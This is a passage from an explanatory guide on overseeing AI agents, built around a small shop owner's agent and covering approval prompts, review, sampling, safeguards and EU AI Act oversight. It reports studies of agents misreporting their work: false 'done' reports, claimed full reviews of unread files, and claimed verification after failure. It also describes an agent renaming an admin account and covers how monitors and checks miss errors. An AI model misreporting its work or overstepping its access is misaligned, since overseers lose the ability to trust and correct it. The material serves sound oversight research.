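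The prompt should give the owner what she needs to decide. For a refund, that means the customer's name, what went wrong, the item's price, the refund amount, and how long she has to cancel. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be reversed. They also suggest letting users refuse a whole approach, not only one step. If the owner turns down a refund, she should also tell the agent not to compensate the customer another way, or it may send a gift card instead.

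Nobody has established how many prompts a person can handle well in a day, but 50 is probably too many for someone running a shop. If she gets that many, she should change what the agent can do without asking. OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives similar advice and recommends narrow permissions for specific routine commands over broad ones that let almost anything through. Clicking "allow" 50 times is weak evidence that a prompt is unnecessary, since she may have stopped reading after the tenth. Before she turns the prompt off, she should reread ten of those requests and check that she would still approve them.

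Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. If the owner gets only four of these approval requests a day, she has time to read every one.

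## Reviewing an agent's finished work

Someone who answers four approval requests a day doesn't read most of an agent's work, and some work is hard to judge before it is complete. Suppose the shop owner asks her agent to change the website's checkout so that delivery is free when a customer pays more than $50 after discounts. The agent edits the code in a separate copy of the site and places two test orders. The $60 order gets free delivery and the $40 order doesn't, so the agent reports that everything works. But the new code uses the price before the discount, so a customer who pays $48 for a $60 order with 20% off also gets free delivery.

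This is a silent defect, an error in finished work that the available checks do not reveal. The owner can still reject the new checkout because she hasn't published it yet, but whether she finds the mistake depends on what she examines.

### What a reviewer can examine

| What she examines | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The result | Whether the work looks right in the cases she tries | Other cases, and harm done along the way |
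| The agent's report | What the agent was trying to do | Anything it left out or got wrong |
| The trace | Which tools the agent used, and with what inputs | Why it made a choice, and what it failed to consider |
| Tests | Whether the work behaves correctly in the cases they cover | Every other case |
| The changed system and its logs | What is actually in place now | Whether that is what she wanted |

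*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can produce a correct result and still take harmful actions along the way. The owner therefore also needs the trace or the shop's logs.

Tests can miss problems that their writer didn't think of. In mathematics, software can check some proofs completely, but passing tests doesn't prove that the code for a checkout is correct. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. For example, an agent that forgot about discounts is unlikely to test a discounted order.

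The owner can find evidence in the changed system that doesn't depend on what the agent reports. Zhu and Cai list database fields, transaction receipts and comparisons of code before and after a change as examples. They also warn that an agent can produce a web page that looks right while changing the wrong account. The owner therefore has to confirm that a receipt belongs to the customer and order she is checking.

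### An experiment with 36 programmers

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find silent defects. They had 36 people, most with intermediate Python skills, do six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it broke a requirement but passed every check. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

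Participants did two rounds of tasks, with one task of each kind per round, and saw their results after the first round. They resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in round one and 18 of 35 (51%) in round two. By round two, everyone had both seen their results and had practice, so either or both could explain the improvement.

Success also varied widely by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so neither 28% nor 51% is a general rate. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

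Participants were usually confident even when they failed to resolve the silent defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 such tasks (79%). Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes of reading would have caught the remaining defects.

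In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks. In 23 tasks the extra checking was only general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its code. In 40 tasks they examined a specific risk, and in 35 of those they obtained evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of the 35, the participant still didn't recognise the problem.

Whether a reviewer catches an error can depend on which check they run. In one task, an agent wrote code to keep a customer's running balance, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

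A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

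### Reading a web agent's trace

A reviewer who can't judge the result directly may read the agent's trace instead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review the work of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran tasks with the agent and reviewed the results. One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family of four. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive.

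The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the checklist. They used each design on different tasks, which may account for some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart can present a sensible plan convincingly while hiding a step that went wrong.

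For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the checklist and linked each requirement to the relevant part of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with a version of the original. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old one. The study had so few participants that even this gain in speed is uncertain.

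Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of only two judgments out of 48. Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one didn't help them find more errors. But it made them more confident when they missed one, raising their average confidence rating from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

The green ticks next to completed requirements may have contributed, because the display also ticked requirements that the trace wrongly recorded as met. A shop owner who uses such a checklist should treat each tick as the agent's claim and follow the link to the evidence.

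### Developers' shortcuts

Working developers have to fit checking around other work, unlike participants in an experiment, who have time set aside for it. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one company. The developers rarely watched agents live, and when they did, they mostly glanced at the screen. This is probably in part because they split work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly.

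They talked most about reviewing finished work, and they used four shortcuts to do it. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan instead of the work. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons and its summaries for anything odd. When the work involved something unfamiliar, they trusted the agent. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and was more confident when they agreed.

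Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is fair because nobody can read everything. But all four shortcuts could miss the fault in the checkout. The plan includes free delivery above $50, both test orders pass, the code looks tidy, and an owner who doesn't program has to trust work she can't judge.

Some developers were much stricter. One approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. But another developer in the same interviews let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where mistakes mattered little.

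Developers also found agents' code slower to understand than their own. One spent quite a while working out how to make a very small change, such as a new font size. Asking the agent to fix a mistake meant more reading, because it might change other code too. Agents take on longer jobs now than they did in mid-2025, so both problems have probably grown.

### When the agent's report is wrong

A reviewer in a hurry will probably start with the agent's own report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate inside companies may differ.

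Many false claims appear in reports of real work. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place. In another, an agent reported that a fix was live and healthy. The health check was real, but it was for an older version that was still running.

Agents also claim to have read things they haven't. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap, so it misled the user in more than half of all runs. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that opened every file. Newer models have since replaced several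 of those tested.

An agent's claim to have verified its work may be worth very little. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines 45 programming tasks that one agent failed. The agent wrote a final report on 35 of them, and in all 35 it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three of those cases, it had noticed a discrepancy and blamed it on something other than its own work. If the agent makes the same claim when it succeeds, a reviewer learns nothing from the claim.

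*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to identify 6,623 failures in Reddit posts, and 17.3% involved misrepresentation, such as reporting an action the agent never took. In addition, 73 experienced users rated short scenarios, and the kinds of failure they rated as most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. The Reddit data covers only problems people chose to post about, and the ratings are opinions rather than measurements of what people catch. Still, a reviewer shouldn't assume that serious mistakes will be obvious.

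### Evidence the agent did not write

Mittal and colleagues point out that users currently have to rely on the agent's report or inspect the trace themselves. They recommend that products provide evidence from the system, such as screenshots or short replays. For a refund, the payment company's record would be even better, because the agent can't edit it.

Another AI model can do some of this checking if it starts from the same kind of evidence. *StateAct* (2026) describes a system in which a separate model checks the work whenever an agent declares a task finished. The checker gets the original instructions and access to the computer but doesn't see the agent's explanations, which are also hidden from the model behind Claude Code's auto mode. It has to find the result itself, and it rejects evidence found only in extra files the agent created.

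Even independent evidence can be about the wrong thing. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a research job in which the checks on a connection to an outside service passed by reusing saved replies. The checks never contacted the service, so they couldn't show that the connection worked.

Sun and colleagues also built AgentMonBench, which tests how well AI models identify decisions that a user should check. For one part, they made 500 program changes that each altered documented behaviour but still passed the existing tests. When models worked from the program itself, the best score for locating the changed code was 0.56 out of 1. It rose to 0.71 when software first grouped the code by what it did and linked each group to its source.

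In another part, models read the records of 100 real programming sessions and had to find a decision in each that deserved the user's attention, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. Working from the original records, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. The average for three of the models fell from 67% for the shortest third of records to 42% for the longest third. The strongest models now available were not tested, but the results are a reason not to leave this job entirely to software.

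Telling an AI reviewer what to look for helps it find false claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, each report and its trace, with guidance on common kinds of false claim. It found 87% of the false claims, compared with 60% when they just asked the same model whether it could find any. This kind of check compares the agent's report with its records, so it may miss a requirement that the agent misunderstood from the start.

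Someone also has to check that the AI review took place. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that software could count a cancelled review as complete. An owner who relies on a second model should occasionally give it a known mistake and see whether it responds.

### How many jobs to check

If the agent completes 1,000 jobs a month and a proper review takes six minutes, reviewing every job would take 100 hours. The owner can review a random sample instead. She is more likely to find an error if she reads more jobs, and she will find it sooner if she reviews more often.

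Let p be the fraction of jobs that are bad and q her chance of recognising a bad job when she reviews it. A randomly chosen job then reveals a problem with probability pq, and reveals nothing with probability 1 − pq. If she reviews n jobs, they all reveal nothing with probability (1 − pq)^n, so

chance of finding at least one bad job = 1 − (1 − pq)^n

Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 jobs are bad, and a reviewer recognises 80% of the bad jobs she reads. Each job she picks at random then has a 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 chance of being a bad one that she recognises. If she reads 30 jobs, her chance of finding at least one bad one is 1 − (1 − 0.016)^30, or 38%. She would need to read 186 jobs to reach 95%.

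Silent defects make this harder. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment resolved 28 of 71, or about 40%. If the catch rate q is 0.4, the owner has a 21% chance of catching at least one defect by reading 30 jobs, and she needs to read 373 to reach 95%. Reading 15 jobs with a catch rate of 0.8 also gives her about a 21% chance, so she can read half as many jobs without lowering her chance if the extra time on each job doubles her catch rate.

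Finding nothing wrong in 30 jobs is weak evidence that the agent is doing well. Even if 12% of its jobs were bad and a reviewer recognised 80% of the bad ones she read, she would find nothing wrong in 30 jobs about one time in 20.

She can improve her chances by choosing to review jobs that are more likely to be bad. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 jobs involve refunds or website changes, including 16 of the 20 bad ones. The other 800 are routine replies, and four of them are bad. Her catch rate is still 80%.

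| Which 30 jobs she reads | Chance of finding at least one bad job |
|---|---|
| 30 at random from all 1,000 | 38% |
| 30 from the refunds and website changes | 86% |
| 30 from the routine replies | 11% |
| 25 from the refunds and website changes, 5 from the replies | 81% |

Targeting more than doubles her chance, but only because she guessed correctly where the errors were. If she looks only at refunds and website changes, she won't find out if the agent starts giving customers the wrong opening hours. Including five routine replies a month gives her some chance of finding that, and lowers the chance she gets from targeting by only five percentage points. She can't use the targeted sample to estimate how often the agent goes wrong overall, because 8% of the refunds and website changes are bad, compared with 2% of all jobs.

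The formula treats the jobs as independent, which is close enough when she reads a small part of the total. But one cause often produces many errors. If a refund is wrong because she worded an instruction badly, every refund since she wrote it may be wrong. Once she finds one bad job, she should stop sampling and search for others like it.

### What review gains and loses

A reviewer sets her own pace, so she can look up the maker's temperature limit or serve a customer without missing anything. She also sees the whole result at once, so she can notice that the new checkout contradicts the delivery page, which might not be obvious from any single edit. Hindsight also helps, because by the evening a customer may have replied that the refund was wrong, or the day's payments may not add up.

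A reviewer who sees the work only after the agent finishes can't stop it when it goes wrong. If the agent misunderstood the task in the second minute, she may find an hour of useless work. Short jobs waste little time this way. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that correcting an agent partway through didn't get it back on track anyway, and that the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

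Someone who reviews the work afterward also loses context. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents may pay a different price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A later reviewer would have had to find the same detail in a long trace without knowing that it mattered.

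### A review in order

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives instructions for an AI model that judges agents' work, most of which also suit human reviewers. The model must list every requirement separately, match each to something it has observed, rerun the tests and treat the agent's claims as unverified. Nobody has tested the full procedure below, but each step guards against a mistake that reviewers or agents made in these studies.

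1. Before opening the agent's report, write down what the work must do. For the checkout, delivery must be free above $50, after discounts, and customers who pay less must still be charged for it.
2. Look at what has changed, using the website's comparison of old and new code or the payment company's records instead of the agent's list. Confirm that the change is on the right site and in the right version. An owner who can't read code may need someone who can.
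3. For each requirement, think of a likely mistake and a case that would expose it. Work out the right answer first, then try the case. A $60 order with 20% off should include a delivery charge.
4. Read the agent's report and pick out the claims that would affect the decision to release the work. Find evidence for each. If the agent reports that it tested the checkout, see which orders it placed.
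5. Search the trace for actions outside the task and for assumptions the agent made where the instructions were unclear. Leave its explanations until last, because a reasonable story makes a wrong answer easier to accept.
6. If something is wrong, send the work back with the case that failed. When it returns, compare it with the version already reviewed and repeat every case, not just that one.
7. Release the work, reject it or undo it, and write down any mistake. Memory is a poor substitute for a log. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall an agent failing them, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind they were studying.

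The owner should use all seven steps to review a change to the checkout. For a reply about where a parcel is, the owner only needs to compare the message with the carrier's tracking page.

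## Leaving an agent unattended and dividing up the oversight

The shop owner can check a parcel reply hours after the agent sends it, so she doesn't have to be there while it works. But while she is away, a mistake the agent makes at nine can affect everything it does until she returns, and an email to the wrong customer can go out before anyone can stop it. She can reasonably leave the agent alone if she first sets up delays, limits and software to do part of what she would have done at the screen.

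### How an early mistake spreads

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed. Anyone who looked at the chat in the first few minutes would probably have seen that the message had gone to the wrong person.

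The study also looked for the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, most of which were answering research questions. In the 88 runs from the main collection, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the failure showed a median of 67% of the run later. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. An agent or software flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents usually changed their next step but kept the mistaken belief.

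An AI model produced these figures by reading the records, and no person has checked a sample of its judgments. In 59% of the 88 runs, though, it placed the error within one step of the decisive mistake that human labellers had marked. The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents fail. The runs show how errors spread through an agent's work, but none of them changed a shared or outside system, so they can't show how much irreversible harm follows.

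*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a simple model to show that correcting errors during a run can make a large difference. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each later step has a 5% chance of turning an uncorrected error into an irreversible failure. With no correction, about one run in ten gets through 100 steps without such a failure. With a 25% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, about six in ten do.

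Shorter runs help too. If each step independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, a ten-step run has a 90% chance of finishing without an error, while a 69-step run has only a 50% chance. In a survey of 86 working systems that the study cites, 68% already ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

For each failed run, the AI model also judged which controls could have addressed the error. An independent checker that read the evidence the agents ignored could have done so in 74% of these runs, and a statement of the task's goals and limits, fixed before the start, in 67%. The figure was 43% for checking beliefs against the real system and 33% for human review. Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place, so the percentages indicate where a control might help but don't measure how well it works. Still, they suggest an easy precaution for a long job. The owner can write down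 what the agent must and must not do, and have a second model compare the agent's plan and first few actions with that statement before the agent continues.

### What makers publish about stopping and repair

An owner may find little information about how a product handles mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the less a person supervises an agent directly, the more accountability depends on the software and procedures around it. They examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, to see how clearly each described these arrangements.

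Forty documents clearly described the agent's tools, and 37 clearly described its traces. Only six clearly showed where someone could stop an action before it had consequences, four described an independent check, and two explained how to recover from a mistake. Many of the others mentioned such controls but gave too little detail to tell how they worked.

Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their technical detail, and one person classified them. The counts therefore describe only what these documents explain, and don't show that products lack the undocumented controls or that the documented ones work. A buyer can still ask the seller about what the documents don't explain, starting with which actions the product can reverse and for how long.

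### Preparing for an absence

| Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Drafts and staging | Lengthens time to harm until someone releases the work |
| Delayed sending | Lengthens time to harm by a fixed period |
| Backups and undo | Lengthens time to harm for whatever they cover |
| Spending and rate limits | Caps the loss |
| Narrow credentials | Caps the loss by limiting what the agent can reach |
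| Automatic halts | Caps the loss by ending the run |
| Alerts | Shortens time to detect |

Staging means collecting the agent's proposed actions in a waiting area and releasing them later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes one system that holds outgoing actions and checks them as a set before releasing them. At the shop, such a check could catch supplier orders that together exceed the bank balance. Staging fails if the agent can change a draft after someone has checked it, so the approval should apply only to the exact version the person read. It also fails if the agent has another tool that sends things immediately.

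Delayed sending spares the owner from approving each email, but wrong emails go out if she doesn't check the outbox in time. Suppose emails wait an hour before they are sent, and she notices 80% of the mistakes in the emails she checks. If she checks the outbox every hour, she stops 80% of the wrong emails. If she checks every four hours, she sees only a quarter of them in time and stops 20%.

A backup can restore only what was saved in it. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. Restoring a file also doesn't retract a message about it, so Shi and DiFranzo recommend describing undo by the consequences it reverses, not just the command.

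Going back to an earlier state can erase the agent's record of a payment it has already made, and the agent may then pay again. The same can happen when a confirmation is lost. If the payment company issues a refund but the connection drops before the agent receives the reply, the agent may try again and refund the customer twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost confirmations in 12 kinds of task, including subscription renewals and wire transfers. When the software simply retried, it duplicated the action in 53% of 960 trials. The researchers then attached a unique reference to each request so that the receiving service could recognise a repeat. This removed all duplicates in the three tasks where the service supported such references. Six other tasks had no protection against repeats, so the overall rate fell only to 45%.

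The main tests used two small open models, but follow-up tests on commercial models also found a gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault. The owner should ask the payment company whether it recognises repeated requests. If it doesn't, the agent should look up the refund before trying again, and leave the case for her if it can't tell what happened.

A spending limit works even when nobody recognises the mistake, but losses between reviews may exceed the limit. Suppose an agent can refund $200 a day, the limit resets at midnight and the owner reviews refunds at six in the evening. The agent could issue $200 between one review and midnight, then another $200 before the next review, so she could lose $400. A limit also blocks correct refunds on a busy day and doesn't prevent errors small enough to fit under it.

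Narrow credentials are passwords or access keys that allow only the actions a job needs. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two sets of permitted actions can look equally capable but differ greatly in how much a mistake can affect. For example, an agent that issues refunds needs to return money from existing orders, but not to send money to new bank accounts. Permissions tend to grow as people add access for one job and forget to remove it. If each key has an expiry date, its owner has to decide again whether to grant the access.

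An automatic halt ends the run when the agent crosses a preset limit, such as by issuing more than five refunds in ten minutes or repeating a step without progress. Rules against stalling could have caught the error in 40% of the failed runs, again according to the AI model's assessment. A halt can leave a job half done, so the owner needs a list of what the agent completed.

Someone who leaves an agent unattended also needs to know if it has stopped. In 26 of 58 failed runs in one collection, a content filter at the model's provider shut down the agent in charge. In 25 of these, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. A person who reviewed only that answer would have assumed that the agents had finished.

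Alerts should come from the payment system or the website where possible, because an agent reports some faults much more reliably than others. In an experiment the study cites, agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. Someone also has to read the alerts. If the shop's system sends one at three in the morning and the owner sees it at eight, her time to detect is five hours, so overnight alerts should also halt the agent automatically.

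### Patrols and alarms

Legislators have a similar problem with government agencies, which make far more decisions than any legislature can examine. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for the US Congress to supervise these agencies. In police-patrol oversight, members of Congress look for misconduct themselves, while in fire-alarm oversight they wait for the people affected to complain.

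*Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins's later restatement of the argument, says legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms because they spend less time searching, hear about problems that matter to voters, and get credit for fixing them. Someone still has to make complaints possible. US law does this by requiring agencies to announce that they are considering a new policy, invite comments and deal with the evidence they receive, which gives people the information and time to object before the decision.

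The shop's customers can alert the owner to problems if they know how to reach a person. Each automated reply could include a reference number and a contact address that the owner checks herself. Shi and DiFranzo recommend a reference number so that people can challenge an action without access to the agent's trace. Only one of their 63 documents clearly described a way to challenge an action, and that document was about AI design in general.

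Some mistakes give nobody a reason to complain. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) discusses research on public services in which clients complain about a benefit they were refused, but not about one they wrongly received. A customer who gets $180 for an $18 mug may well keep quiet. If the agent underpays ten customers and overpays ten others, the owner may hear from most of the first group and none of the second. She might conclude that the agent is too strict and tell it to be more generous, which would increase the overpayments.

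Too many alarms are also a problem. Cameron and Gordon describe an analysis of courts in which the higher court stops paying attention when a judge disagrees with colleagues too often. People can also start ignoring software alerts, even fairly accurate ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 jobs are bad, and an alert goes off for 90% of the bad jobs and 5% of the good ones. The owner gets 67 alerts, and 18 of them, about one in four, are real. If she can cut false alarms to 1% of good jobs without missing more bad ones, she gets about 28 alerts, and nearly two thirds are real.

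A complaint can also come too late. McCubbins notes that an agency acts first, and that Congress's response usually requires both chambers and the president to agree. The owner can change the agent's instructions on her own, but she may be no more able than Congress to undo what has already happened.

In government, the threat of a complaint can work even if nobody makes one, because officials who expect Congress to punish them may avoid trouble. The shop owner shouldn't count on alarms to have this effect on her agent. A complaint prevents the agent's next mistake only if she changes its instructions, tools or limits.

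She therefore needs some patrols, mainly for mistakes that benefit the customer or that the customer can't see. She can check refunds by comparing the amounts paid with the prices of the damaged items. She can rely more on complaints to catch late or missing replies, because customers notice those themselves.

### A month at the shop

Suppose the agent does 1,000 jobs in a four-week month. All the figures in this comparison are invented to show the method.

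| Job | Number | Bad jobs | Loss from each bad job | Arrangement in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine replies | 736 | 8 | $10 | Retrospective review of four a day |
| Product-safety replies | 60 | 2 | $400 | Review before release |
| Refunds up to $50 | 150 | 6 | $20 | Automated check |
| Refunds above $50 | 30 | 2 | $120 | Approval prompt |
| Website changes | 20 | 2 | $200 | Review before release |
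| Stock orders | 4 | 0.5 | $600 | Live supervision |

The agent gets one stock order wrong every two months, on average. The owner watches stock orders live because the wholesaler's website has no drafts, and a wrong quantity stays in the basket for several minutes before the agent pays, which gives her time to catch it. The automated check blocks any small refund that exceeds the item's price. The agent has no tool for deleting customer records, so she doesn't have to supervise deletions.

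She compares three regimes and values her time at $30 an hour:

- **Watching only.** She watches everything and does nothing else. The agent takes two minutes for each reply or refund, 20 for a website change and 12 for a stock order, which adds up to 40 hours. She notices and stops 60% of the mistakes.
- **Review only.** Everything takes effect immediately, and she reads it all at closing time. She needs one minute for each reply or refund, ten for a website change and six for a stock order, or 20 hours in total. She notices 80% of the mistakes. When she notices one, she can still prevent half the loss from a reply, a quarter from a refund, 90% from a website change and all of it from a stock order.
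- **The mix.** She notices 80% of the mistakes in whatever she reads, approves or watches, since no watch lasts longer than 12 minutes. Approving a refund takes one minute, and the other times are the same as before. For the routine replies she samples, she can again prevent half the loss. The software stops 70% of the wrong small refunds. She spends another hour a month answering alerts and testing the limits, which brings her total to 8.5 hours.

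For each kind of job,

expected loss = bad jobs × loss from each × (1 − share of the loss prevented)

With review only, for example, the product-safety replies cost 2 × $400 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = $480.

| | No oversight | Watching only | Review only | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine replies | $80 | $32 | $48 | $75 |
| Product-safety replies | $800 | $320 | $480 | $160 |
| Refunds up to $50 | $120 | $48 | $96 | $36 |
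| Refunds above $50 | $240 | $96 | $192 | $48 |
| Website changes | $400 | $160 | $112 | $80 |
| Stock orders | $300 | $120 | $60 | $60 |
| **Expected loss** | $1,940 | $776 | $988 | $459 |
| Owner's hours | 0 | 40 | 20 | 8.5 |
| **Loss plus her time** | $1,940 | $1,976 | $1,588 | $714 |

Watching everything prevents $1,164 of losses but takes $1,200 of her time, so she would do slightly better with no oversight. The mix has the lowest expected loss and takes less than half as much time as review alone. Most of its advantage over review alone comes from the product-safety replies, which she reads before customers can act on them.

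The comparison slightly understates how much loss review can prevent, because the owner could hold everything back until closing time. That would prevent 80% of all losses, leaving $388, and her 20 hours of work would bring the total to $988. She would lose less than under the mix but work 11.5 more hours. The total leaves out the cost of slower answers to customers.

The ranking depends most on the assumption that a wrong routine reply costs only $10, because the mix leaves 85% of routine replies unread. If a wrong one cost more than about $56, holding everything for review would be cheaper than the mix. That could happen if "routine" replies included delivery promises to wholesale customers. Holding everything would also be cheaper if the agent treated nearly half of the wrong product-safety replies as routine and sent them unread.

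Watching would cost the same as reviewing at closing time if she noticed 80% of mistakes while watching instead of 60%. At 60%, watching is cheaper only if her time is worth less than $10.60 an hour.

The 80% catch rate is probably too high for website code, since programmers resolved only about 40% of silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. At a 40% catch rate, the mix would cost $160 more, for a total of $874, and still be the cheapest option. If one bad instruction made every refund wrong for a week, the losses could be much larger under any form of oversight, and a daily spending limit would matter more than the catch rate.

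With the mix, the owner would learn slowly what a wrong routine reply costs, because she would find only about one a month in her sample. Before relying on the $10 figure, she could spend about ten extra hours reading every routine reply for one month. She could expect to find six of the eight mistakes and ask those customers what happened next.

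## Whether later review meets legal requirements for human oversight

Under the mixed approach, the shop owner reads only a sample of routine replies, and only after customers have received them. EU law generally allows this for questions about parcels. It would require more oversight if she used the agent to decide whom to hire.

Suppose the shop is in the EU, she advertises for an assistant, and 80 people apply. The agent reads the applications overnight, ranks them and writes 60 rejections. She could watch it work, read the rejections before it sends them, or read them the next evening, after it has sent them.

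### Which agents the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, applies its oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment. The others have a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or remote biometric identification. The same model can therefore be high-risk in one use and not in another. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classes an agent that screens CVs as high-risk. An agent that answers customers and issues refunds mainly has to meet transparency rules, unless it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance.

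A business that buys a general-purpose agent could end up with a high-risk system without noticing. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent that its maker presents as useful for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the maker clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. If the maker excludes recruitment and the business uses the agent for it anyway, the business may take on the maker's legal duties, which a small shop could hardly meet.

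Reading every rejection wouldn't take the agent out of the high-risk category either. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect classification because it doesn't change the system's purpose.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus took effect on 27 July. A system already in use before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

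There is little guidance so far. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act's existing definitions cover agents, but describes the Commission's thinking about them as "only preliminary". The Commission must also issue guidelines on the oversight, logging and user duties, but had not done so as of May 2026. Companies that follow the EU's official technical standards can presume that they comply. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The standard on logging and human oversight was still in development.

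### Article 14 clause by clause

Article 14, the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, mainly regulates how providers, the companies that make AI systems, design them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, current to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Providers can build the necessary controls into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Having one AI model check another's work would not be enough alone, because the overseers must be natural persons.

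Human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other safeguards. These risks include turning down an applicant because of her age, but not losing $162 on a refund. Oversight must also be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

The provider must enable the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour, and interpret its output correctly. For the owner, that might mean knowing that the agent tends to misread CVs with a gap for childcare. If it scores someone 62 out of 100, she also needs to know whether that means a weak applicant or an application with half the information missing.

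The overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement offers modest protection, because neither training nor instructions prevented the bias in experiments.

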